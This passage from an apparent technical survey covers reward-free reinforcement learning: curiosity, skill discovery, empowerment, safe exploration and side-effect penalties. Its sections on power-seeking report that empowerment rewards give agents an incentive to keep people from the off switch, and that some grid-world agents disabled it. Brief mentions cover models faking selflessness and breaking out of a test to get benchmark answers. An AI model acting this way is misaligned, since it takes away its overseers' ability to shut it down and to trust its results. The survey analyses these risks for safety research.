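Curiosity was the strongest family overall, but entropy methods have both the highest and lowest figures here, so the details of a method matter as much as its family. Mohamed and colleagues measured how much an agent explored, without a world model, while Keller and colleagues measured how useful the experience was later, so the low figure for C-TeC doesn't contradict Mohamed and colleagues' results. Keller and colleagues also had to adapt each method to their system, which limited C-TeC to looking no further ahead than the end of a short imagined sequence.

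Never Give Up multiplies the RND reward by a measure of how different the current situation is from others in the same episode. In Craftax, an agent that had explored this way for 5 million steps scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice. An agent starting from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. For one task, exploration therefore took more steps than it saved. If a second task benefited equally, the two tasks would take 6 million steps in total instead of 6.2 million, and each further task would save another 2.6 million.

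In a simulated kitchen, an agent that explored with RND opened the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner, with a 20% success rate.

The 11 rewards for control did worst with images. Several beat random exploration on the movement tasks but gave no benefit in Craftax. Keller and colleagues suspect that these methods do poorly because they have to estimate mutual information, which is much harder from an image than from a few joint angles.

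## Skill discovery, empowerment and the pursuit of control

Curiosity rewards lead an agent to things it hasn't seen or can't predict. Another group of intrinsic rewards is based on control, meaning how far the agent's choices determine what happens. Some of these methods teach the agent a set of separate behaviours, called skills, for a person to choose from later. Others lead it to situations where it has many options. Rewards for control did worst with images in the comparison by Keller and colleagues, so they aren't an obvious choice for a robot with a camera. They matter for safety because an agent rewarded for control has a direct incentive to gain more control and to stop people from switching the agent off.

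### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number $z$ at random, for example from 1 to 50, and gives it to the policy as a second input. The policy keeps that number for the whole episode. After every step, a second network, the discriminator, looks at the situation $s$ and guesses which number the policy received. The reward is

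$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it, here 1/50. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the correct number, the reward is $\log 0.9 - \log 0.02 = -0.11 + 3.91 \approx 3.8$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If it can only guess, it gives every number a probability of 2% and the reward is 0.

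DIAYN's average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, for the same reason as in DISCERN. But DISCERN gives the policy an image to match, while DIAYN labels each skill with a number, and training the policy and discriminator together determines which behavior each number stands for.

The second term is the same whatever the agent does, but it removes an incentive to end the episode early. Since $\log q$ is never positive, without the second term the reward would never be positive either, and the agent's best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible, which in some of the test environments it could do by falling over. Adding 3.91 keeps the reward positive as long as the discriminator does better than guessing.

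Eysenbach and colleagues also draw each skill's number equally often. An earlier method learned how often to draw each one, and it favoured skills that were already distinctive. The other skills got little practice, so the method ended up using about a tenth as many skills.

"Diversity Is All You Need" tested DIAYN on simulated robots, with the simulator's measurements as input instead of images. The half-cheetah, a running robot, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. Some of its skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping benchmark, where ordinary algorithms trained on the benchmark's reward reach 1,000 to 3,000, but a skill that only stood still could also score 1,000. A four-legged robot learned to walk along many different curves but never in a straight line.

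For longer tasks, the researchers trained another policy to choose which skill to use next. With this policy, the four-legged robot learned to visit a series of points in order, although it received a reward only on reaching each one. It did better still when the researchers used their knowledge of the task to limit the discriminator's input to the robot's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took the robot.

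### Small differences are enough

The mug robot could earn almost the full DIAYN reward without touching anything. It could learn 50 arm poses, each a few centimetres from the next, and hold one for a whole episode. If the discriminator can tell the poses apart, every step earns close to 3.9 nats, and moving the mug can't earn more than that.

*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN) acknowledges that a slight difference can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. DIAYN therefore also rewards the agent for acting randomly, because skills that act randomly have to stay further apart to remain recognisable. Even so, the agent doesn't always explore far. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, trained DIAYN in a maze for 250,000 steps. Its skills followed clearly different paths, but none reached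 the right-hand side of the maze.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the problem to mutual information itself, which measures how easily a discriminator can tell skills apart but not how far apart they are. Fifty poses a centimetre apart score the same as fifty poses a metre apart if the discriminator recognises both sets equally well. METRA therefore replaces mutual information with a measure based on temporal distance, the fewest steps the agent needs to get from one situation to another. This works with images because the number of steps doesn't depend on how the situations look.

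In practice, a network turns each image into a short list of numbers $\phi(s)$, and each skill $z$ is a direction in the space of these lists. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z \qquad\text{with}\qquad \|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le 1$$

The policy learns to move as far as possible in the direction $z$. The network learns to maximize the rewards while keeping each step at most one unit long.

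Holding a pose now earns nothing, and neither does waving the arm back and forth, because each movement back cancels the reward for the movement out, as in potential-based shaping. The total reward depends only on how far the agent has got from its starting point by the end of the episode. In the earlier example, the arm can reach its goal position in 10 steps but moving the mug takes 80, so changing the pose can earn at most 10, while moving the mug can earn up to 80. Since $\phi$ has room for only a few numbers, the network scores highest by encoding the mug's position and leaving out most of the poses.

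Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, three of which provided only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Only METRA discovered varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around when learning from images. Curiosity methods mostly produced chaotic movement, because a body has so many combinations of joint angles to try. But they also did reasonably well in a simulated kitchen.

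METRA can also pursue a goal image $g$ without further training, by choosing the skill that points from $\phi(s)$ towards $\phi(g)$. It did better than LEXA, the explorer-and-achiever method described earlier, on all five sets of goals. But the researchers had coloured the floor so that the agent could work out its location from the image, and real floors may not provide that information.

One limitation of METRA might be useful for a kitchen robot. Its distance is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the number of steps in the shorter of the two journeys. Sweeping a mug off the counter might take five steps, but no number of steps will restore the broken mug. METRA can value this change at no more than 5, which gives the robot little incentive to break things, though no penalty for doing so. Park and colleagues consider the symmetry too restrictive where actions are hard to reverse,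 and suggest a distance that can differ by direction. A designer should check whether that change would give the robot more incentive to break things.

### Which tasks the skills can solve

The easiest way to use a set of skills is to try each one on the task and keep the best. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that this can miss most of the policies a person might need.

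Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent each policy as a point. The coordinates here are the shares of time the policy spends in each state, with later visits discounted. If the number of states is finite, the points fill a shape with flat sides and corners. Any reward that depends only on the state has a best policy at one of the corners, and every corner is best for some such reward. A complete set of skills would therefore need a policy at each corner.

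Mutual information can be written as an average distance from the centre:

$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the point for skill $z$ and $\rho(s)$ is the average over all skills. Maximising this pushes the skills to the corners, so every skill is optimal for some reward. That reward may be one nobody wants, such as a reward for keeping the arm folded.

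However, the skills don't reach all the corners. At the maximum, they all have the same divergence from the average. With $|S|$ states, it takes $|S|-1$ numbers to specify the average, because the shares add up to 1. The common divergence is one more unknown, which makes $|S|$ in total. Each skill adds an equation, so $|S|$ skills determine all the unknowns, and another skill would satisfy the equations only by coincidence. The method therefore finds at most $|S|$ distinct skills, and any more are duplicates. There can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, the method finds at most 10 skills, and there can be up to 1,048,576 corners.

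A robot with a camera can encounter so many situations that it will never reach the limit on the number of skills. The real problem is that there are fewer skills than possible tasks, and that gap can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the skills make a good starting point for further learning. In their setting, an opponent chooses the reward after the first phase, and the agent is then penalized for changing how often it visits each state. The average over the skills, which the agent gets by choosing a skill at random, is the starting point that does best in the worst case. But the proof assumes that the agent can adjust how often it visits each state directly, in one exact step, whereas a real agent can only change the weights of its network and find out by trial what that does.

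DIAYN's experiments give the idea some practical support. Starting from the best skill made learning faster on all three bodies, although the comparison didn't count the steps spent learning the skills.

### Measuring control

DIAYN measures how much a skill number reveals about what happens. Empowerment applies the same idea to the agent's actions, and gives each situation a score. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, write it as

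$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(s'; a \mid s)$$

Empowerment is the mutual information between the action $a$ and the next situation $s'$, maximized over all ways of choosing actions. In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of a channel, with the action as the message sent and the next situation as the message received.

Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions. In open space, each move leads to a different square, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If walls surround the robot, every action has the same outcome and empowerment is 0. Without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the agent can reach.

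Randomness in the outcomes of actions reduces an agent's empowerment. A robot that can go left or right has 1 bit of empowerment if it always moves in the direction it chooses, 0.53 bits if it moves the opposite way one time in ten, and 0 bits if it does so half the time. A television showing static adds no empowerment, because the agent can't choose the picture.

The score can also cover several steps. In open space, a robot that can wait or move in four directions can reach 25 squares within three steps, which gives a score of 4.6 bits. At the end of a corridor one square wide, it can reach only four, which gives 2 bits. But the score becomes useless if it covers too many steps. In the grid that Schneider and colleagues used, the robot could get almost anywhere within 32 steps, so nearly every square had the same score. They solved this by adding up the scores for different numbers of steps,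 with less weight on the longer ones.

They then trained agents to seek out squares with high empowerment before giving them a place to reach. With a simple learning algorithm, these agents needed less practice to reach their goals than agents starting from scratch. The earlier training had no clear benefit for agents using PPO, a more advanced and widely used algorithm.

Schneider and colleagues also tried a starting policy close to the one the 2021 theorem supports, which spreads the agent's visits evenly. It helped, but less than seeking high empowerment did. The theorem is about the worst possible task, while the experiment averaged over all the goals in the grid, so the two results don't conflict. All these tests used a small grid where the researchers could calculate the empowerment of every square.

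### Keeping options open for safety

A robot with a camera has to estimate its empowerment from images. In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) used one network to compress images and another to compress action sequences. They trained the networks so that the compressed result of a sequence equals the compressed actions multiplied by a matrix that depends on the starting image. A standard formula then gives the channel's capacity without the need to try many action sequences.

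With the result as its only reward, a simulated pendulum learned to swing up and balance upright, a position where small pushes have large effects.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest empowerment as a safety measure, because an agent with many options can still act to avoid a bad outcome. To test this, they put a ball in a square box divided by a thick wall with two tunnels through it. The narrower tunnel was the shorter route to the goal, but it gave the ball less room to move and therefore lower empowerment. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus $\beta$ times the empowerment at each step. As they raised $\beta$, the ball came to take the wider tunnel, even though that route took longer.

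$\beta$ has to be chosen carefully. The discount factor was 0.95, and reaching the goal ended the episode. If open space earned a bonus of 0.1 per step, staying there for the whole episode would earn the ball a discounted total of about 2, more than it would get by heading straight for the goal.

The experiment shows that an empowerment bonus can change an agent's route. It provides little evidence about whether the bonus prevents harm, because nothing in the box could get hurt and the walls only stopped the ball. A tight space may well be risky for a robot, but the measure counts only the robot's options, so a robot that pushes a child's safety gate out of the way would be rated safer.

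### Power as a means and as an end

The agent's options and people's safety clearly conflict when the agent has an off switch. Once the agent is off, it can't affect anything, so its empowerment is 0, the lowest possible score. Rewarding an agent for empowerment therefore gives it an incentive to keep people away from the switch, whatever else they want it to do.

Most arguments about power-seeking AI treat power as a means to some other goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent can also seek power as an end. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that cares only about that reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment picks the region where it has more control.

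They also argue that this drive arises in AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable world and plans perfectly, and in a version of it that learns instead of planning exhaustively. Their proof doesn't seem to establish this. They express an estimate of the agent's empowerment as its true value minus the mismatch between the agent's current policy and the best one. The mismatch shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so they conclude that the agent maximises its empowerment. But removing the mismatch only makes the estimate accurate, and doesn't lead the agent to situations where it has more options. The paper is purely theoretical and has no experiments that could settle the matter. The basic point holds without the proof when a designer uses empowerment as the reward, because control is then the agent's goal.

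Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what happens when control isn't the goal. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the best policy can do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V_R^*$ is the return of the best policy for reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control where it starts. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has to stay off, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

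In their main theorem, Turner and colleagues prove that when one action leads to a copy of everything another offers, plus more, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose an agent that cares about the long run can either switch off or enter a corridor leading to four rooms, and can stay in any of the rooms for good. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the off state and the four rooms, and switching off is best in only 24 of them.

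The theorem is also relevant to agents trained without a task. Turner and colleagues consider many reward functions at once partly because an agent's intrinsic reward may be unknown, and they note that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent both satisfy its curiosity and finish the game. But their results describe optimal policies, which real training may never find. They also show that some rewards make shutting down the agent's best choice.

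### Objections to the theorem

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorem supports fears of AI disempowering humanity. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save whales would seek it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will gather resources at others' expense, but Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this.

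Another objection concerns the way the theorem counts states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and the four rooms remain, Dreamland contains the best state in 20 of every 24 cases, so most reward functions favour going there. Either adding harmless states like this would make real agents safe, which is hard to believe, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

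Thorstad also objects that an agent pursues its own goals, not a random rearrangement of them. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of their values would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't make them likely to commit one. Training likewise selects some goals over others. Thorstad expects capable models to learn good ones, and reports that GPT-4o, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give people tumours for research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do, especially since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment to get a benchmark's solutions.

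These are strong objections to predicting an agent's behaviour from a count of reward functions, but they are much weaker when the agent is rewarded for empowerment, because its designer has chosen one particular reward, and that reward is lowest when the agent is off.

Dreamland might even work on such an agent. A robot that can put the mug in four places gets 2 bits of empowerment from doing so, while ten presses on a keyboard with 26 letters can produce $26^{10}$ different screens, or about 47 bits. The robot might therefore spend all its time typing meaningless text. That would be harmless until someone tried to unplug the keyboard, which the robot might resist because it would lose empowerment.

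Experiments can't yet show how a more capable agent would behave. The tests of empowerment described here used a grid, a pendulum and a ball in a box, none of which included an off switch or another person. The agents had no opportunity to take control from anyone, so their good behaviour is not evidence that a capable agent would behave well. Nobody observed power-seeking in them either. The concern is based on what the reward favours and on the general tendency of better agents to find more of it.

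Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, adds that people might not notice the problem, because if developers combined a drive for empowerment with training on human approval, a model might learn to appear selfless while seeking power. This short position paper doesn't test the idea, but the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object shows that training on approval can reward the appearance of success.

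### Empowering people instead

Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) give an AI assistant the objective of maximising the human's empowerment rather than its own. Schneider and colleagues describe the 2024 work as a way to preserve human autonomy. Hewson mentions a similar proposal by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who define altruism as maximising the number of states that someone else can reach.

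Suppose a robot is rewarded for the empowerment of a kitchen's owner, who can go to the sink, the cupboard, the table or the door. These four options give the owner 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot blocks the cupboard and the door, this falls to 1 bit, so the robot has an incentive to move aside. It also has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because using the switch is one of the owner's options. The robot doesn't need to know where the owner wants to go, so nobody has to write a reward for every task.

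A robot that tries to increase its owner's options needs to know what the owner can do and which outcomes count as different, and both are hard to learn from a camera. More options aren't always better. By this measure, a robot should unlock the cupboard where parents keep the bleach, because that gives their child more choices. If two people share the kitchen, one person's options can limit the other's, and the designer has to decide whose count. And if the owner only wants the mug in the sink, the robot may clear a path to the sink but leave the mug on the counter.

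## Damage done while exploring without a task

A task reward discourages some kinds of damage even when its designer never thought about them. A robot rewarded for putting a mug in the sink loses that reward if it smashes the mug on the way. Without a task, this protection disappears along with any explicit penalties, and the intrinsic reward may favour damage. Under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ novelty bonus, a robot earns 0.01 for seeing the same intact glass for the 10,000th time, but 1 for first seeing it in pieces. The pieces fall differently each time, so the next broken glass may also count as new.

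*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes milder forms of this in simulated robots. A four-legged robot trained with METRA, the skill-discovery method that rewards distance, learned to move mainly by rolling, which could damage a real robot. When the researchers declared half of the floor hazardous, METRA's skills still covered that half, because its reward did not distinguish the two halves.

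### Recoverable and irreversible harm

If a robot leaves a mug on the wrong shelf, someone can put it back, but if the robot breaks the mug, the damage is permanent and the robot can't learn anything more from handling it. Measuring how much the scene has changed doesn't distinguish these cases, because moving a mug across the kitchen may change more of the image than cracking it does.

Damage is easy to overlook in a simulator, where each episode starts with a fresh scene. A robot that breaks a mug in one episode out of ten will break 500 mugs in 5,000 episodes, and nobody has to replace them. Its designer may never notice, because the usual measures of exploration don't count breakages.

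Zhang (2019), in *Generalized Skill Learning, Safety, and Exploration with Flow-Based Models*, trained simulated agents without resets, as a robot in a home would have to learn. One was a four-legged robot that could flip over and never get up again. Zhang solved this by extending the range of its joints so that they worked the same way up and down, but no similar change would make breaking a glass reversible.

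### Limiting the expected cost

The usual way to put harm back into the problem is to add a cost $c_t$ for each harmful event and limit its total:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r^{\text{int}}_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The agent collects as much intrinsic reward as it can while keeping its expected cost per episode at or below $d$. More reward can't outweigh this limit, as it could the fixed penalty per broken mug discussed earlier. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a common way to enforce the limit. The agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future cost and balances them with a weight, which rises during training while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The agent therefore usually exceeds the limit for a while before it learns to stay within it.

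Even an agent that always respects the limit can do a lot of damage. Suppose a broken mug costs 1 and $d$ is 0.001, so the robot may break one mug per 1,000 episodes on average. The agents that Keller and colleagues tested in Craftax explored for 5 million steps, which would be 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Over that many episodes, the robot can be expected to break five mugs, and the chance that it breaks none is

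$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007$$

For a 95% chance of breaking nothing, the risk of a breakage would have to be about one in 100,000 per episode. Confirming a risk that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 episodes without a breakage, or nearly seven months of continuous running at a minute per episode.

### Theory of safe reward-free exploration

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, proved that an agent can stay within such a limit in every episode, including the first. They point out that an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't do this, since it can't tell which actions are harmful until it tries them. Their agent therefore starts with a known cost function and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin $\kappa$.

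The agent first follows the baseline policy and uses the results to build a model of its environment. It also calculates $U(\pi)$, an upper bound on how wrong the model could be about a policy $\pi$. Once the model is accurate enough for the baseline, the agent may try any policy that satisfies

$$\hat V_c(\pi) + U(\pi) \le d$$

where $\hat V_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost according to the model. (One version of the method also leaves some room for random actions.) Suppose the limit is 0.05. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.04 is off limits, but it becomes available when further data cut the uncertainty to 0.02. Among the permitted policies, the agent picks the one with the largest $U$, because that policy will teach it most. When even the largest $U$ is small, exploration ends and the agent can compute a near-optimal policy for any reward, even under a different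 cost limit, as long as some policy satisfies that limit with room to spare.

The guarantee holds with high probability and covers the expected cost, so the five broken mugs above would be consistent with it. The phrase "nearly no additional" in the paper's title is also somewhat optimistic, because it is true only when the safety margin is large. For small environments with a finite number of states, the bound on the number of episodes includes a factor of $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. Huang and colleagues scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1, and $\Delta$ can't be larger than the limit, so a limit of 0.001 makes the factor at least a million. The real number of episodes may be far below the bound.

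*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a method that works with images. The agent trains several world models and earns intrinsic reward where they disagree, as LEXA's explorer does. It also uses the disagreement to be cautious, requiring the expected cost to stay within the limit even under the most pessimistic model. On two simple tasks with exact measurements, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that relied on the models' average prediction broke the limits, as did an explorer that wasn't constrained by them.

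With images, the method greatly reduced violations in simulated navigation compared with earlier methods, but performed somewhat worse. The agent first had 200,000 steps to calibrate its world models, during which safety didn't count. As and colleagues compare this to collecting data under supervision. These steps made up less than 5% of the total, but they are when a kitchen robot would know least about glass.

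### A separate safety policy

An expected total also gives little information about any single moment. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) note in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* that good moments in a sum can make up for bad ones. They instead give the agent two policies. One starts untrained and tries to reach goals. The other has already learned to return the robot to a safe condition, and it takes over near danger.

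The program decides when to switch by estimating how many steps the safety policy would need to reach safety, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. For the pole on a cart, the safety policy took over when the estimate exceeded 70 steps and handed back control when the estimate fell below 30. The program also switched if the robot was about to cross a fixed boundary, such as the end of the track.

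During 500,000 steps of exploration, the safe agent made at most 27 mistakes with the cart, where a mistake meant running off the track or letting the pole tip too far. With a simulated drone, it made at most 7 in a million steps, and some runs had none. An ordinary goal-reaching agent made far more mistakes. On the cart, however, the safe agent reached 70% of its goals compared with about 98% for the ordinary one, partly because some goals were close to the ends of the track. Lowering the upper threshold to 30 steps eliminated the safe agent's mistakes on the cart, but it then reached very few goals.

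All the mistakes with the cart at the 70-step threshold happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the program had switched to it too late. The number of mistakes depended heavily on how well that policy had been trained. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. Each was trained for 2 million steps in a simulator that could start from any situation, including ones on the verge of failure. This approach suits balancing, which works much the same everywhere, but a kitchen robot would need a simulator that realistically models how its owner's glasses break.

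### Learning what is unsafe

*Learning to be Safe* (2020) states that an agent has to explore unsafe actions during pretraining before a learned safety estimate can protect it on new tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) tried to collect examples of unsafe actions automatically. They trained a simulated point robot with a skill-discovery method based on DIAYN, then kept 100 attempts that reached a goal and 100 that hit a block in the way. A second program learned from these 200 recordings which situations were safe and then practised reaching the goal.

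The program that collected its own data took longer to learn than one given recordings from hand-written controllers, but after 50 episodes of practice it had identified a larger safe region, because its more varied data included more of the ways to fail. The collection still needed some supervision. The robot kept getting stuck on the block until Quessy and colleagues added a penalty for hitting it and a bonus for reaching the goal, the kinds of signal they had hoped to do without. They tested the automatic collection only with exact positions, not images.

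In related tests with images and hand-written controllers, the program became too cautious when it had too few recordings. It failed to reach the goal, classified more and more situations as unsafe, and eventually stayed at the start. Discarding recent failures from its memory fixed this and, on the simplest task, cut the number of recordings it needed from 125 to 25.

### Videos of what to do and what to avoid

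Kim and colleagues, whose tests of METRA opened this section, let people show the agent what they want. In most of their experiments, they used four videos of desired behaviour and four of undesired behaviour. A network learns to tell the two kinds apart from pairs of consecutive frames, and its output $\hat p$, between 0 and 1, multiplies METRA's reward:

$$r = \hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

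The METRA reward for each step is multiplied by $\hat p$, so a reward of 0.8 becomes 0.72 if $\hat p$ is 0.9 and 0.04 if $\hat p$ is 0.05. With videos of running and of random movement, the four-legged robot learned to run upright instead of rolling. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few, so it wasn't just copying them.

Kim and colleagues also compared the videos with hand-written rules. For the hazardous half of the floor, a rule giving 1 on the safe side and 0 on the other worked better than the videos. The videos got the half-cheetah to run without flipping, whereas a rule that rewarded running and subtracted a penalty for flipping failed. Normal running sometimes triggered the penalty, which kept the robot from learning to run properly.

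The multiplication can reduce the reward for a bad step, such as breaking an object, to almost nothing, but it can't turn the reward into a penalty. So a robot that smashes a glass to reach the shelf behind it would lose only the reward for the few steps in which the glass broke. The videos also have to come from the robot's own environment, so someone would have to film glasses breaking in that kitchen or simulate the breakage convincingly.

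### Attainable utility preservation

Another way to recognise harm is to use what the agent has learned about its own abilities. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that irreversible damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals may therefore avoid damage that nobody told it about.

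Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary reward functions besides its main reward $R$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return it could get on auxiliary reward $i$ by taking action $a$ and then pursuing that reward as well as possible, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. In the simplest version, with $N$ auxiliary rewards, the agent trains on

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

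where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the mug robot has two auxiliary goals, getting the mug to the table and into the cupboard, with values of 0.9 and 0.7 if it does nothing. Sliding the mug slightly towards the table changes them to 0.91 and 0.69, for an average change of 0.01. Knocking it onto the floor changes both to 0, for an average change of 0.8.

When a novelty bonus is the main reward, the first breakage might earn 1 and a familiar slide 0.1. If $\lambda$ is 1, the breakage still earns 0.2 after the penalty, more than the slide's 0.09. If $\lambda$ is 2, the breakage earns −0.6 and the slide 0.08. The designer has to find a suitable $\lambda$, and in later experiments a high value made agents stop moving altogether.

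The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, unlike a reward for empowerment, which encourages gains. It therefore discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so counts as a gain compared with being switched off. In a small grid world, a planning agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, while one penalised only for losses disabled it. A simpler agent that learned by trial and error also disabled it, because it compared actions only one step ahead and missed most of the effect.

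The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the owner wants. In the grid worlds, Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each view of the game into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. It then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training on four tasks. Side effects here are disturbances to green patterns that the task reward ignores.

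| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary training | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns among randomly growing cells | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

These are good results for a harm signal that the agent learned without anyone defining harm. But the agent had no penalty during the 1.1 million steps it spent learning the signal, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that agents can still make serious mistakes in training. Both papers also used an ordinary task reward, so neither tested the penalty with a novelty bonus. The penalty also depends on what the agent itself can do, and a robot that has no use for the cat loses no ability by hurting it.

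### Prohibitions and tasks

Most of these methods need someone to define the cost, which seems to bring back the hand-written rewards that reward-free training was supposed to replace. The usual reply is that writing a few prohibitions is easier than writing a reward for every task. At two days each, rewards for the 300 household tasks from earlier would take 600 days to write, while ten prohibitions would take 20 days and apply to all the tasks.

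This reply is convincing for limits the robot can check with its own sensors, such as how hard it presses, how fast it moves and where its arm may go. *Guardian* (2025) treats safety as an external rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each situation, so the agent can't trade a violation for more reward. A limit on force would have protected the patient's arm in the simulated care tasks.

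Prohibitions are a much less convincing way to protect everything else in the room. Turner and colleagues argue that listing every constraint is hard for the same reason as specifying a reward, since each action can have many effects. A rule against breaking glasses also needs a way to detect broken ones. Mistakes in prohibitions may also be worse than mistakes in task rewards, because a missing prohibition leaves something unprotected throughout exploration rather than just leaving a chore undone. A curious agent may even seek out unlisted kinds of damage, because they are among the new experiences it is still allowed to have.

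The owner could put the glasses away while the robot explores, but then it wouldn't learn to handle them. The robot could instead learn this from recordings of people handling glasses, without putting any more glasses at risk.

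## Learning from recorded video and reward-free data

People have already filmed a lot of cooking and cleaning, and laboratories keep logs of what their robots did. Most of this data has no reward labels. Ordinary video also doesn't record actions, so an agent learning from it has to infer the actions or start learning without them.

### Working out the missing actions

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), from OpenAI, trained a policy to play the building game Minecraft using videos from the web. Contractors first played the game while software recorded their screens and actions. The researchers used this small labelled dataset to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each moment from a stretch of video. The model then labelled the actions in a large collection of web videos, and the policy learned to imitate the players in them.

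Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because, as *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) explains, the inverse dynamics model also sees the frames that come after the action. If a robot arm is two centimetres further left in the next frame, it must have moved left. A policy sees only the earlier frames, so it has to predict what the player wanted to do. The inverse dynamics model can therefore be trained on a small labelled set, while the policy needs far more video.

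The resulting policy was not directed at any particular task, because it had learned from Minecraft players doing many different things. To make it build a basic house, OpenAI trained it further on demonstrations of the early steps. The policy also received only the last 6.4 seconds of play as input. A kitchen robot with that limit would within seconds forget where it had put a mug.

Minecraft players all use the same controls, so action labels from a few contractors can be used to infer the actions in other players' videos. Kitchen videos, however, show human hands, whose movements don't correspond directly to any robot's motor commands.

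Latent actions avoid the need for labels at this stage. In Genie, a 2024 model from Google DeepMind that learned from videos of platform games, one network encodes the change between successive frames as a short code. A second network predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. If there are only eight codes, each carries at most 3 bits, far too few to describe a whole frame, so the first network does best by encoding what can't be predicted from the earlier frames, such as whether the character jumped.

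The codes are unlabeled, so someone still has to work out which motor command each one corresponds to. The codes may also describe changes that nobody on screen caused. In a platform game, the player's character causes much of the unpredictable change, but in a kitchen video, sunlight or a cat could cause it.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

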